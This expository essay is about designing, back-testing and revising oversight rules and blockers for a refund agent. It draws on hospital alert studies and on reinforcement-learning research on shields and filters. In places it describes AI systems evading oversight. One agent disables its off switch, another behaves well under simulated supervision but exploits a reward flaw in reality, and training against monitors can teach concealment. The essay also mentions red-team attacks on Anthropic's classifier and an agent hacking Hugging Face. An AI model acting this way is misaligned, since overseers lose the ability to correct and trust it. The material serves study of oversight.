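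The 90 cases about faulty machines require the retailer to revise an existing rule, because it now repairs such machines before offering a refund. It has to find every copy of the old rule, which may appear in the agent's instructions, the payment tool and the website. If it changes only one, the agent will receive contradictory instructions. The new rule also needs a start date, because customers who bought a machine under the old terms may still be entitled to a refund.

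### Back-testing the draft

The retailer runs the draft rule about cards over two months of records. It would have stopped 420 refunds. Supervisors had denied 54 of them, and a second reviewer had upheld those denials. The other 366 went through. Auditors examine a random 100 of the 366 and find that 12 were wrong, which suggests about 44 bad refunds in the whole group:

| | Refunds the rule would stop | Bad | Acceptable |
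|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors denied | 54 | 54 | 0 |
| Went through | 366 | about 44 | about 322 |
| Total | 420 | about 98 | about 322 |

About 98 of the 420 stops, or 23%, would have been justified. Without the audit, the retailer would have counted only the 54 known cases and put the share at 13%. The estimate is rough, because 12 errors in a sample of 100 could reflect a true rate from about 6% to 20%. The share of justified stops could therefore be from about 18% to 30%.

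Supervisors never see refunds of £100 or less, so many of the 366 had no reviewer, and the fact that a refund went through doesn't mean somebody approved it. A back-test also assumes that the agent and the customers would have behaved the same way with the rule in place. Once the agent can't pay a different card, it may propose a bank transfer, and some customers will learn which explanation gets past the rule. Replaying a few dozen of the cases with the rule switched on would show what the agent tries instead.

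### When a rule may be wrong most of the time

Whether 23% is good enough depends on what happens after the rule stops a refund. Let *b* be the number of bad refunds that the rule would newly prevent and *L* the average loss on each. Let *g* be the number of acceptable refunds it would stop and *c* the cost of each needless stop. The rule is worth having if

$$bL>gc$$

Supervisors already caught 54 of the 98 bad refunds, so *b* is 44. The rule is worth adding if preventing one bad refund matters more than avoiding 322/44, or about 7.3, needless stops.

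If the average bad refund loses £80 and the rule holds refunds until a supervisor has checked them, a needless stop might cost £3 in staff time and delay. The ratio of £80 to £3 is about 27, well above the threshold of 7.3, so the rule would save money even if supervisors caught only half of the bad refunds it sent them. But if the rule refuses refunds, an honest customer may complain or shop elsewhere. If each needless refusal costs £25, the ratio is only 3.2 and the rule loses money. A retailer that credited the rule with all 98 bad refunds would calculate a threshold of 3.3 and conclude that refusing refunds nearly broke even.

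Low precision is more acceptable when the action is severe or impossible to reverse. A rule that holds payments above £5,000 could be worth a few minutes of checking each time even if only one in 50 of the held payments is bad. But needless stops also do harm that is hard to express in pounds, because people who see mostly harmless requests tend to approve the dangerous ones too. Of the additional refunds that the refund rule would send to supervisors, 88% would be fine.

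The retailer therefore examines the acceptable refunds in the audit. In nearly all of them, the bank had replaced an expired card and the new card carried the same name. The retailer changes the draft rule to hold a refund only if the names differ or the original card still works. This version would have stopped 110 of the 420 refunds, including 48 of the 54 that supervisors denied. Auditors check all 62 others and find 30 bad ones, so 78 of the 110 stops, or 71%, would have been justified. But the narrower rule misses about 20 of the 98 bad refunds.

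The 71% is probably too high because the retailer adjusted the rule to fit these same records. It should set aside some records before drafting and use them only for a final test.

### Warning-only mode, owners and review dates

A new rule can run in warning-only mode in two ways. It can silently record what it would have stopped, so that supervisors' decisions provide an independent check on the rule. Or it can display a warning and let the supervisor continue, which shows how people react to the warning but also affects their decisions. The retailer could use the silent version for four weeks and then the visible one for two.

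Based on the back-test, the revised rule should flag about 13 refunds a week. If it flags 90 in the first week, the retailer should look for a fault before letting the rule stop any refunds. For example, the payment company may have started writing customers' surnames first, so no names match.

Rules that work at first can fail later. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) describes similar patterns of broken alerts in hospital software at different organisations. Alerts failed after software upgrades, transfers between computer systems and changes to the codes they relied on. A yearly review could catch such a fault months late, so the retailer should also retest its rules whenever the payment software changes.

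Each rule needs an owner with the authority to change or remove it. The owner should keep the cases that led to the rule, the back-test and the expected number of stops per week. Otherwise, a manager who finds the rule two years later can't tell whether it still prevents anything, and will probably leave it in place to be safe.

### What hospitals learned from overridden alerts

Hospitals have studied objections to automatic rules for over two decades. Their software displays an alert when a patient's record matches a rule, such as one about two drugs that interact badly. The clinician can override the alert and usually gives a reason. Unlike at the retailer, the software interrupts a person, but an override can reveal a faulty rule just as a denial can.

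*Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) examined such overrides at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston. The group had collected override comments for audits, but nobody used them to repair the alerts until a student happened to notice how angry some were. Over nearly two years, 282 rules produced alerts, and 120 of those rules received at least ten comments. The researchers read up to 50 comments per rule and checked them against the patients' records.

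They found 62 broken rules and another 13 that left out important information. Together these made up more than a quarter of all the active rules. The definition of "broken" was strict, because one alert that contradicted the rule's stated logic was enough. Some of the 62 may therefore have worked most of the time. Three of the faults show how much a comment can reveal:

| Alert | Typical objection | Fault | Result of the repair |
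|---|---|---|---|
| Low or missing potassium in patients on digoxin, a heart drug | The patient's potassium was normal | The rule misfired when the laboratory had entered a word, such as "hemolyzed" for a damaged sample, instead of a number | Weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474 |
| Heart patient without a beta blocker | The patient was already taking carvedilol | The software listed carvedilol in a different class of drugs | Unknown, because other changes happened too |
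| Blood test due for patients on cyclosporine | The patient used only eye drops | The rule ignored how the patient took the drug | No significant fall in alerts |

The last repair fixed a real fault but barely changed the number of alerts, so a team that judged revisions only by alert count would have called it a failure.

Aaron and colleagues also tried to rank the rules so that a hospital with little time could start with the worst. When they ranked rules by the share of alerts that drew a comment, eight of the top 20 had a fault, fewer than the 12 or so that a random choice would have found. Ranking with a list of words and punctuation that suggest annoyance found 16. A trained classifier found 17 but required people to label comments first. Because the comments averaged 25 characters, the hospital group decided to have its staff read them all. It now emails each day's comments to the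 team that maintains the rules, with the cranky ones highlighted.

This method can find rules that have been broken since their first day. A control chart can miss them because a rule that has always misfired may do so at a steady rate. But people comment only on alerts they see, so the method doesn't reveal when a rule fails to produce an alert that it should.

Elsewhere, override reasons have been much less informative. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 38% of them and chose "physician approved override" for another 43%, which records only that a doctor agreed. They typed their own text in fewer than one case in 200, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as a single repeated letter. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction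 alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) found that many of the reasons were that the alert was inaccurate. Others were meant to pass the matter to a colleague, who often couldn't see the message. The retailer should therefore offer its supervisors a short list of specific reasons, such as "wrong recipient", and have someone read what they type.

An override may also have nothing to do with whether the advice is correct. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, and in 650 of those overrides they planned to measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. These doctors might have accepted the same advice later in the appointment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive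 Alerts* describes a similar problem with an alert about patients' existing medication. Pharmacists and doctors share the task of checking this medication, and the alert appeared when a doctor opened the record before the pharmacist had finished. Rewriting the medical advice would not have fixed either alert.

### What happened when a hospital removed alerts

A hospital that keeps adding alerts without removing any eventually has too many. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system whose inpatient staff received 53,106 interrupting alerts a month and spent about 71 hours on them, or less than five seconds per alert.

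*Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes Clickbusters, a programme with which Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville tried to reverse this growth. The hospital had 419 alerts, which appeared 488,425 times a week. Staff accepted only 9.1% of the alerts that interrupted their work. Twenty-four doctors, nurses and other staff each chose alerts to review in two rounds in 2020. They looked at how often people accepted an alert, read override comments, checked the medical evidence and consulted the departments affected. They then tested any changes before releasing them.

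The participants reviewed 84 alerts. They changed 42, turned off 10 and left 32 as they were. Alerts then fired 71,227 fewer times per week, a drop of about 15% after adjusting for changes in the alerts that nobody had modified. One unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness accounted for 40,813 of that drop. A retailer with hundreds of rules should therefore start by reviewing the few that stop the most actions.

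McCoy and colleagues counted alerts but didn't measure the effect on patients, so their study can't show whether patients became safer. The programme also gave prizes, including one for removing the most clicks, which could tempt people to turn off useful alerts. The requirement to review the evidence and consult other departments offered some protection against this.

Before retiring a rule, the retailer should find out what the rule alone prevents. It can return the rule to silent mode for a month while supervisors review every refund the rule would have stopped. If they find no bad refunds among 60, the true share of bad refunds is probably below about 5%. That would justify retiring a rule about small refunds, but not one about payments of £5,000. A rule may also stop few bad actions because its presence in the agent's instructions keeps the agent from proposing them, so the retailer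 should remove it from the instructions during the trial too.

### How Anthropic revised auto mode

The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode caught far more planted commands than paid testers did, but Anthropic still found gaps in it. The company keeps an internal log of incidents in which agents misbehaved, for example by deleting shared branches of code. It also paid outside specialists to attack the classifier. In August 2026, it described several recent changes:

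- **Hard denials.** The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service, even if the user asks for them. A user who wants to go ahead has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own prohibitions.
- **Data and destinations.** New rules distinguish secrets from other sensitive information and specify where each may go. Before the agent uploads code, the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted.
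- **Context before destructive commands.** Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier receives a list of the changes that would be lost.

The last two changes give the classifier facts as well as instructions. Uploading the same code can be routine or a serious leak, depending on where it goes, and no wording of the instructions could separate the two cases without information about the destination. The retailer's rule has the same weakness unless the payment tool can check whether the original card still works.

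Anthropic tested the revisions with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding work and shared the successful ones. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

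The new rules also improved results on unseen attacks, so they did more than fit the examples that prompted them. If the old rules missed 120 of 1,000 attacks (12%), the revised rules would catch 60 of those 120 but miss about 18 (2%) of the 880 that the old rules caught. A revised rule, like a retrained agent, therefore also needs testing on cases that the old version handled correctly.

The attacks were more malicious than anything the agent does unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in normal use. Anthropic also published no figure for how the revision affected harmless actions, and a classifier can catch more attacks just by blocking more actions of every kind.

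### When repeated approvals become standing permissions

Records of approvals can also lead to new rules, usually with much less scrutiny. A Claude Code user who has approved the same kind of command 20 times can write an "allow-rule" for it. In June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users had such a rule, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Many of these rules are much broader than the approvals behind them. About 5% of users allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts a particular interpreter, such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so someone who adds such a rule after approving 20 harmless Python scripts has also allowed one that deletes every file. Separately, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the software not to ask again about shell commands.

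Auto mode ignores the broadest allow-rules because they would let commands skip the classifier. It does not delete them, so they apply again when the user switches to another mode. A user who has forgotten writing such a rule could lose this protection without noticing.

A permission should be back-tested like a prohibition, but to find the bad actions it would have allowed. Suppose a supervisor at the retailer is tired of approving refunds for regular customers and proposes to let all of those up to £200 through automatically. Over the past two months, this rule would have avoided 900 reviews but allowed 14 refunds that supervisors rightly denied. At £150 each, those refunds would have cost £2,100, while avoiding the reviews would have saved only £900 at £1 each. An expiry date would limit the damage if a permission that seemed safe turned out not to be.

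Even a sensible permission can need exceptions. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, in which an agent may pay a supplier's regular invoices under $5,000 without asking but must still stop in a case involving the supplier's bank details. The person who gave the permission was thinking about the amount, and probably not about where the money would go.

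### How observed behaviour changes published rules

OpenAI revises the Model Spec partly in response to how its models behave. It says the usual reasons for an update are public feedback, patterns staff notice during testing, changes in its safety policies and new products. When training teaches a model something that conflicts with the document, OpenAI treats the conflict as a serious bug and changes either the model's behaviour or the text.

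The clearest documented example is the Model Spec's former advice that models show their working before answering a difficult calculation. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that its newer models no longer need this advice because they learn to do so through reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company removed a wider set of outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning on 18 August 2026. A retailer that switches to a better model could also remove instructions it wrote to compensate for the old model's mistakes, after checking that the new model does as well without them.

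A new rule is harder to trace to a particular behaviour. In September 2025, OpenAI added principles for agents, such as staying within an agreed scope and limiting side effects, but it linked them to the release of a new product. The October 2026 version added explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* places that revision in the context of an incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. The timing suggests a link, but OpenAI's release note, as reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, does not mention the incident.

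The same version moved the principle about side effects to "user level", so a user can now override it with an explicit instruction. thezvi regrets the change but reports Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The retailer should also write down who may override each rule. For example, it might let a supervisor approve a refund to a spouse's card but let nobody approve a refund larger than the order.

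Editing a published document doesn't change a model's weights. OpenAI usually describes behaviour that it expects to achieve within about three months, and it acknowledged in October that its models did not yet fully match the new text. The retailer's agent reads the rules at the start of every conversation, so a revision can take effect with the next customer, but only if the agent follows it. OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible. The retailer can build a smaller set from its own records, using some of the 54 denied refunds and an equal number of legitimate refunds to replacement cards. It can then run these tests each time it changes the rule or the model.

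## Whether an agent learns from having its actions blocked

A new rule in the retailer's payment tool can stop refunds to the wrong card from the first day. Whether the agent also stops proposing them depends on when and how its weights change.

If an agent's weights are fixed, blocking one of its actions, such as a refund for a coffee machine, does not change the model. A note in the scaffold such as "refunds go to the original card" can influence later runs until someone deletes it or the scaffold fails to retrieve it. If a safety layer replaces some of the agent's actions during training, the blocks can change the weights, but the result depends on how the training program assigns credit for an action that never took place. A developer can also change the weights by training on the intervention records later, using methods such as behaviour cloning or training on preference pairs.

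### A two-action example

Suppose the agent can make only two proposals. "Safe" pays the original card and "unsafe" pays a new one. The payment tool silently turns every "unsafe" into "safe". The customer gets her money either way, so the training program gives a reward of 1 in both cases. (All figures in this example are invented.)

The program estimates the value *Q* of each proposal from the rewards that follow it, so both values settle at 1. The kind of formula that described a supervisor's denials also turns these values into choices:

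$$P(\text{unsafe})=\frac{e^{Q(\text{unsafe})/\tau}}{e^{Q(\text{unsafe})/\tau}+e^{Q(\text{safe})/\tau}}$$

Here τ controls how often the agent picks the proposal with the lower value. The values are equal, so the agent proposes "unsafe" half the time whatever τ is. Nobody notices while the tool is working. If the retailer moves the agent to a payment tool without this feature, half the refunds will go to the new card.

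Suppose the program subtracts 0.5 each time the tool replaces a proposal. The value of "unsafe" falls to 0.5 and, with τ = 0.1, the agent proposes it 0.7% of the time. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent would propose it 27% of the time.

The program could also credit the reward to the action that took place. Each time a proposal of "unsafe" is replaced, the program would then update its value for "safe", and its value for "unsafe" would never change from the starting guess.

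| How the program credits a replaced proposal | Value of "unsafe" | Value of "safe" | Share of "unsafe" proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward to the proposal | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Reward minus 0.5 to the proposal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Reward to the executed action, starting guess 0 | 0 | 1 | Almost 0% |
| Reward to the executed action, starting guess 2 | 2 | 1 | Almost 100% |

A real team could make the first mistake without noticing. If the log contains the agent's proposal and "refund completed", but not the change of card, a program that rewards completed refunds will reward the agent for proposing the wrong card. The record therefore has to include both the proposed action and the executed one.

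A penalty also teaches the agent the blocker's mistakes, and the agent may keep them after someone has corrected the tool.

### Shields that have to stay on

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes the same choice between punishing a replaced action and rewarding it. Its "shield" is a program that blocks or replaces unsafe actions during and after training. A developer writes the safety rules in a formal language and supplies a simplified model of how the environment can behave. An algorithm then treats the task as a game against the environment and finds every situation from which the agent can still avoid breaking a rule. The shield forbids only actions that could take the agent outside those situations.

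One of their examples is a 100-litre tank. An open valve lets in up to two litres a second and has to stay open for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because by the time an overflow was visible, it would be too late to prevent.

The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can wait for the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. If it replaces the choice, the training program can punish the original proposal or give it the reward that the safe action earned. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to remain in place after training in both cases. Punishment makes unsafe proposals less attractive, but the trained agent may still make them. If unsafe proposals earn the safe action's reward, the best learned policy can include them, since the shield makes them harmless.

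The shield provably enforces the rules if the simplified model is accurate, and it provably blocks no more than it has to. A learning method that reliably finds a solution without a shield will still do so with one, because the environment combined with the shield is a new environment of the same mathematical type. This guarantee covers the agent and the shield together, not the agent alone.

In tests on two grid worlds, a simulated car, a submarine game and a water tank, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned faster. But in one grid world, only an agent that wasn't penalized for being blocked found the shortest route. That agent ranked three actions at each step, and the shield chose the first safe one. Penalizing an agent for being blocked can therefore make it too cautious or distort its choices in other ways.

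Some later work presents it as an advantage that the agent need not learn safety. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that computes the shield before training, so that the agent can learn the task without also having to learn by trial and error how to avoid danger. An agent trained this way may learn very little about how to avoid danger on its own.

### Human blocking in video games

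In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) combined blocking with a penalty and measured how often the agent still attempted forbidden actions. Two of the researchers supervised agents learning three Atari games. They defined a "catastrophe" as moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

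A person watched every frame for about four and a half hours, replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones and penalized the agent each time. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours. The agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the catastrophe rate fell from 0.005 per frame without oversight to 0.0001.

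The Pong agent did learn from the blocks. While the person was supervising, about one observation in 166 was an attempted catastrophe. After 200,000 frames, the rate had fallen to about one in 100,000. But the trained agent still attempted about 12 catastrophes per thousand games, all of which the Blocker caught.

To find out why, the researchers stopped updating the agent's weights and made it always choose the action it rated highest. It then stopped attempting the blocked actions. When training continued, the attempts returned, even without randomness in the agent's choices. Saunders and colleagues therefore attribute them to "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training overwrites earlier learning. Once an agent stops making a mistake, it no longer receives the penalty for it, so its recent experience doesn't reinforce what it learned. In a comparison where nothing was blocked after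 the first phase, agents that received only large penalties also continued to cause catastrophes.

A released refund agent can't forget in this way because its weights are fixed, but each new round of training could bring back an old fault. The retailer should therefore keep some blocked refunds from earlier rounds in its training data. *FAITH* (2026) describes a similar precaution for a robot's safety filter, which keeps learning from stored unsafe situations after the robot has stopped getting into them.

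In Road Runner, an early Blocker worked well for 16 million frames, until the agent found a place on the screen where the Blocker failed to recognise the danger and where losing a life let the agent repeat an easy level for more points. Deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels, retrained it and cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. A retailer could similarly benefit from checking a few hundred of its supervisors' decisions before training a classifier to imitate them.

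Supervision also becomes less efficient as the agent improves. The Pong Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes, and a person took 0.8 seconds to judge each observation. The agent attempted a catastrophe once every 166 observations, so collecting the examples took about four hours. At one attempt per 100,000 observations, it would have taken 110 days. A team that wants an automatic blocker should therefore collect examples while the agent still makes many mistakes.

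### Why the training algorithm matters

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) tests what four algorithms learn when a supervisor can change an action before it happens. Three of them estimate an action's value from its immediate reward and the discounted value of the next action, but differ in which next action they use. Q-learning uses the best action available. "Virtual Sarsa" uses the action the agent would choose, even if the supervisor then replaces it. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action that actually takes place. The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, tries variations of the whole policy and favours those that earn the most total reward.

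Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the behaviour that would be best without a supervisor. Empirical Sarsa, if it converges, accounts for future interventions but not for the one that may replace the current action. Directly maximising total reward, as the evolution strategy does, accounts for both.

They tested the algorithms in two small games. In the first, a supervisor might stop the agent before it reached its goal unless the agent disabled its off switch. In the second, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random.

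| Algorithm | Disabled the off switch? | Drank the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The algorithms that left the off switch alone did so because they ignored changes to their actions. They ignored the effects of the whisky for the same reason. An agent that doesn't adapt to its supervisor is easier to stop, but it may keep proposing actions that the supervisor always blocks.

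The proofs for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa assume that the agent repeatedly experiences every action in every situation. A blocker that never fails makes this impossible. In the two-action example, crediting only the executed action therefore leaves the value of "unsafe" at its starting guess. Langlois and Everitt also did not test policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models. The retailer therefore can't use their results to predict what a particular refund agent would learn, but the results are a reason to ask its developer which action the training program credits.

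### Removing a safety filter after training

In *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Caltech measured what happens when a filter disappears. A simulated robot had to cross a flat area to a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. A filter checked each proposed movement and changed it as little as possible if it was unsafe. If *h* is the distance to the nearest obstacle, **v** is the proposed velocity and α is a constant, a movement is safe when

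$$\nabla h\cdot \mathbf{v}\ge-\alpha h$$

The left side is the rate at which the distance grows, so the robot may approach an obstacle quickly from far away but has to slow down as it gets closer. With α = 1 per second, a robot one metre from an obstacle may approach it at up to one metre per second. If its proposed speed is 1.5 metres per second, the filter reduces it to 1.

Some versions of the robot also received a penalty based on the proposal, not on the corrected movement:

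$$r_{\text{penalty}}=\min(\nabla h\cdot\mathbf{v}+\alpha h,\,0)+e^{-\lVert\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{v}_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2/\sigma^2}-1$$

The first term measures how far the proposal broke the limit, and the rest measures how much the filter had to change it. A safe proposal gets no penalty. With σ = 0.5, the penalty for the robot in the example is −0.5 + 0.37 − 1, or about −1.13.

The researchers trained four versions and tested them in 1,000 random environments. The table shows how often each robot reached its goal:

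| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The two robots trained behind the filter were almost indistinguishable while it was on. When it was off, the one that had never received the penalty did worse than a robot trained with no filter. The ordinary rewards already punished collisions, but a robot behind a filter hardly ever collides, so it probably had little chance to learn from them.

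When tested without the filter, the robot trained with only the penalty did about as well as the one trained with both, so the penalty accounts for nearly all of the lasting benefit. The filter mainly prevented accidents during training and sped up learning. It may also have helped the robot cope with unpredictable movement. When the researchers added random disturbances during training, success without the filter was 91.7% for the robot trained with both and 87.6% for the one trained with only the penalty.

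Even the robot with both kinds of training failed in 7.3% of environments without the filter, compared with 1.0% with it. That failure rate may be acceptable if a filter is impractical. The researchers wanted to avoid running one on a real humanoid robot because its computing power is limited and its sensors are noisy. Their humanoid climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without a filter, even when an operator's commands would have made it collide, but they didn't report success rates for these trials.

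Other robotics researchers prefer to keep the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives a proof that training with a filter need not limit the robot's eventual performance, provided the same filter is used in deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls using the same filter in training and deployment critical, because the robot learns to choose strategies that avoid needless overrides. In *FAITH*, the task reward contains no safety term, and the researchers evaluate the robot and its filter together.

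These positions are compatible because they apply to different conditions. A limit in a payment tool costs almost nothing to run, so the retailer can keep it permanently and accept an agent that relies on it. The retailer can't rely on its supervisors in the same way, since they get tired, go on holiday and may review a smaller share of refunds next year. For mistakes that only supervisors catch, the retailer should include a penalty or a correction in the training.

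### Corrections that leave the base model unchanged

Some methods use corrections to improve the agent's behavior by adding something to the model without changing the model itself. This avoids damaging the model's other skills, but the improvement disappears if someone removes the addition.

Murray, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FlowDAgger*, worked with robot models that turn random noise into a movement over several small steps. In a given situation, the noise alone determines the movement. When a person corrects the robot, the software runs those steps backwards to find the noise that would have made the frozen model produce the person's movement. A small added network then learns to supply suitable noise for each situation:

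$$a=\pi_{\text{frozen}}\big(s,\,\pi_{\text{small}}(s)\big)$$

Half of each training batch comes from corrections and half from the robot's own successful runs, so that the small network keeps doing what already worked.

FlowDAgger raised the success rate of the robot model π0.5 by an average of 25 percentage points across 12 simulated tasks, after 50 extra runs per task. This was the largest average gain of the methods compared, and FlowDAgger was best on eight of the tasks. Success rose from 64% to 89% on an assembly task and from 36% to 59% on closing a box. Retraining all of the model's weights on demonstrations worked better for closing the box, raising success to 70%. FlowDAgger's small network can only select among movements that the frozen model can produce, so the method may be a poor choice when the model lacks the necessary skill.

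Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, did not train the robot's model or a network to steer it. They turned corrections into costs. A person takes over and explains why, for example that the robot should keep a mug upright when placing it on a plate. A model that understands images and text proposes a rule that would explain the correction, and the software checks the rule against the recorded interventions. Each rule has the form

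$$C=C_{\text{gate}}\,(C_{\text{correction}}+\lambda\,C_{\text{task}})$$

The gate is 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise. The correction term measures how far the robot departs from what the person wanted, and the task term penalizes movements that hinder the job. The frozen model generates several movements, the software predicts their effects, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest cost. In an invented example where λ, the weight on the task term, is 0.5, a tilted movement scores 0.8 for correction and 0.1 for the task, for a total cost of 0.85. An upright movement scores 0.1 and 0.3, for a total of 0.25, so the robot chooses it. Far from the plate, the gate is 0 and the rule has no influence.

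The method reached 61.0% average task progress on real robots with only five to eight corrections per task. Bahety and colleagues compare this with 35.1%, which appears to be the result of the next-best method rather than of the robot's model alone. The rules also worked with objects in new positions and in new scenes. The person's explanation probably helped a lot, because a movement alone doesn't show whether the person cared about the mug's angle, its height or its distance from something else.

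*Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes HASP, which begins with rules and can later use them for training. Each rule is a short program that checks whether to intervene and, if so, changes the agent's next action or adds a warning to its context. For example, if the agent is about to answer a question before reading its sources, a rule can make it read them first. The software writes these rules from the agent's past failures, so the interventions are automatic, not human.

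A language model with 7 billion parameters answered 31.2% of web-search questions correctly when it could search repeatedly, and 51.0% when HASP's rules could also intervene, with no change to its weights. When the lessons were put in its prompt as advice instead, it answered only 20.5% correctly, which suggests that it often failed to follow them. In mathematics, the rules raised the average only from 34.2% to 35.9%, perhaps because a wrong line of reasoning is harder for a short program to recognise.

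HASP also stores what the agent proposed, what the rule changed and what happened next. It scores each intervention on its timing, form, correctness and outcome, and gives negative weight to needless ones. The researchers then used these records to train the model through LoRA, which learns a small set of additions to a model's weights. Accuracy on the web-search questions rose to 59.3% with one training method and 62.5% with another. The second also used example solutions from GPT-4o, so its gain can't be attributed to the interventions alone. To find out how much the model itself had learned, a developer would have to test it with the rules switched off, because active rules could account for part of the score.

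| Method | What the corrections change | Did the base model change? |
|---|---|---|
| FlowDAgger | A small added network that supplies the noise | No |
| OopsieRecover | Costs that select among the model's suggestions | No |
| HASP, rules only | Programs that alter actions or add context | No |
| HASP with later training | The rules' interventions become training data | Yes, through LoRA |

The boundary between the agent and its oversight can become unclear in such systems. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a second agent that decides when to take over from a robot, what to do instead and when to return control. This second agent learns at the same time as the robot, so if takeovers become rarer, either one may have changed.

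### Keeping some checks out of training

Langlois and Everitt also tested an agent whose reward had a flaw it could exploit. The agent could do a task in reality or in a simulation. Before any real task, a supervisor simulated the agent's behaviour and aborted the task if the agent exploited the flaw. The agent earned 2 for doing the real task without exploiting the flaw, earned 3 for exploiting it, and lost 3 if the supervisor aborted the task.

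The agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa tried to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor caught them each time. The Empirical Sarsa agent chose the simulation, where it could exploit the flaw for a reward of 1 without supervision. The agent trained with the evolution strategy behaved well in the supervisor's simulation but exploited the flaw in reality. That agent earned the most, but Langlois and Everitt consider the agents that got caught arguably preferable because they made the flaw in the reward obvious. The experiment had only three situations and a few actions, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it would happen with a language model.

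Training an agent against a monitor's flags can teach it to conceal bad conduct instead of behaving better. This is a reason to keep some checks out of training, so that at least one measure of the agent's behaviour hasn't influenced what it learned. The retailer could train on supervisors' upheld denials and reserve its random audits for evaluation. It should not use the audit results as rewards or to select training examples. It should also avoid trying dozens of versions and releasing the one with the best audit result, because that selects for behaviour the auditors miss.

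The reserved check shouldn't rely on the same evidence as the training monitor. Otherwise it may share the monitor's bias, as OpenAI's user trial of the flattering GPT-4o probably did. The workshop's findings on returned machines would work, because they don't depend on how the agent describes a claim.

Suppose a classifier flags 6% of refunds before retraining and 1% afterwards, but audits find that 4% of all refunds are bad both times. The agent has learned to avoid the flags without making fewer bad refunds. The retailer should look for the cause before it trains the agent again. If it uses the audited cases as training examples, it needs new cases for the next audit.

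## Testing whether the agent improved or only its supervision

After retraining its agent and adding a rule to the payment tool, the retailer loses less money to bad refunds. (All its figures are again invented.) The agent may be proposing fewer of them, or the oversight layer may be stopping more. To find out which, the retailer has to measure the attempt rate *a*, which is how often the agent tries an unwanted action, separately from the layer's catch rate *c*. The harm that gets through is

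$$h=a(1-c)$$

Suppose the old agent attempted 20 bad refunds per 1,000 tasks and the layer caught half of them. A better layer and a better agent could reduce the harm by the same amount:

| | Attempts per 1,000 tasks | Catch rate | Stopped | Paid | Paid if the layer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Better layer | 20 | 90% | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Better agent | 4 | 50% | 2 | 2 | 4 |

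The retailer's accounts would look the same after either change. But if the layer fails completely, perhaps because a software update disables the payment tool's checks, the retailer pays 20 bad refunds per 1,000 tasks with the old agent and four with the better one. If the layer is off for only a tenth of tasks, the retailer pays about 3.8 per 1,000 with the old agent and the better layer, and 2.2 with the better agent.

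The number of denials rises from 10 to 18 with the better supervision layer and falls to 2 with the better agent, although the harm is the same in both cases. The drop from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session among Anthropic's staff is therefore ambiguous on its own.

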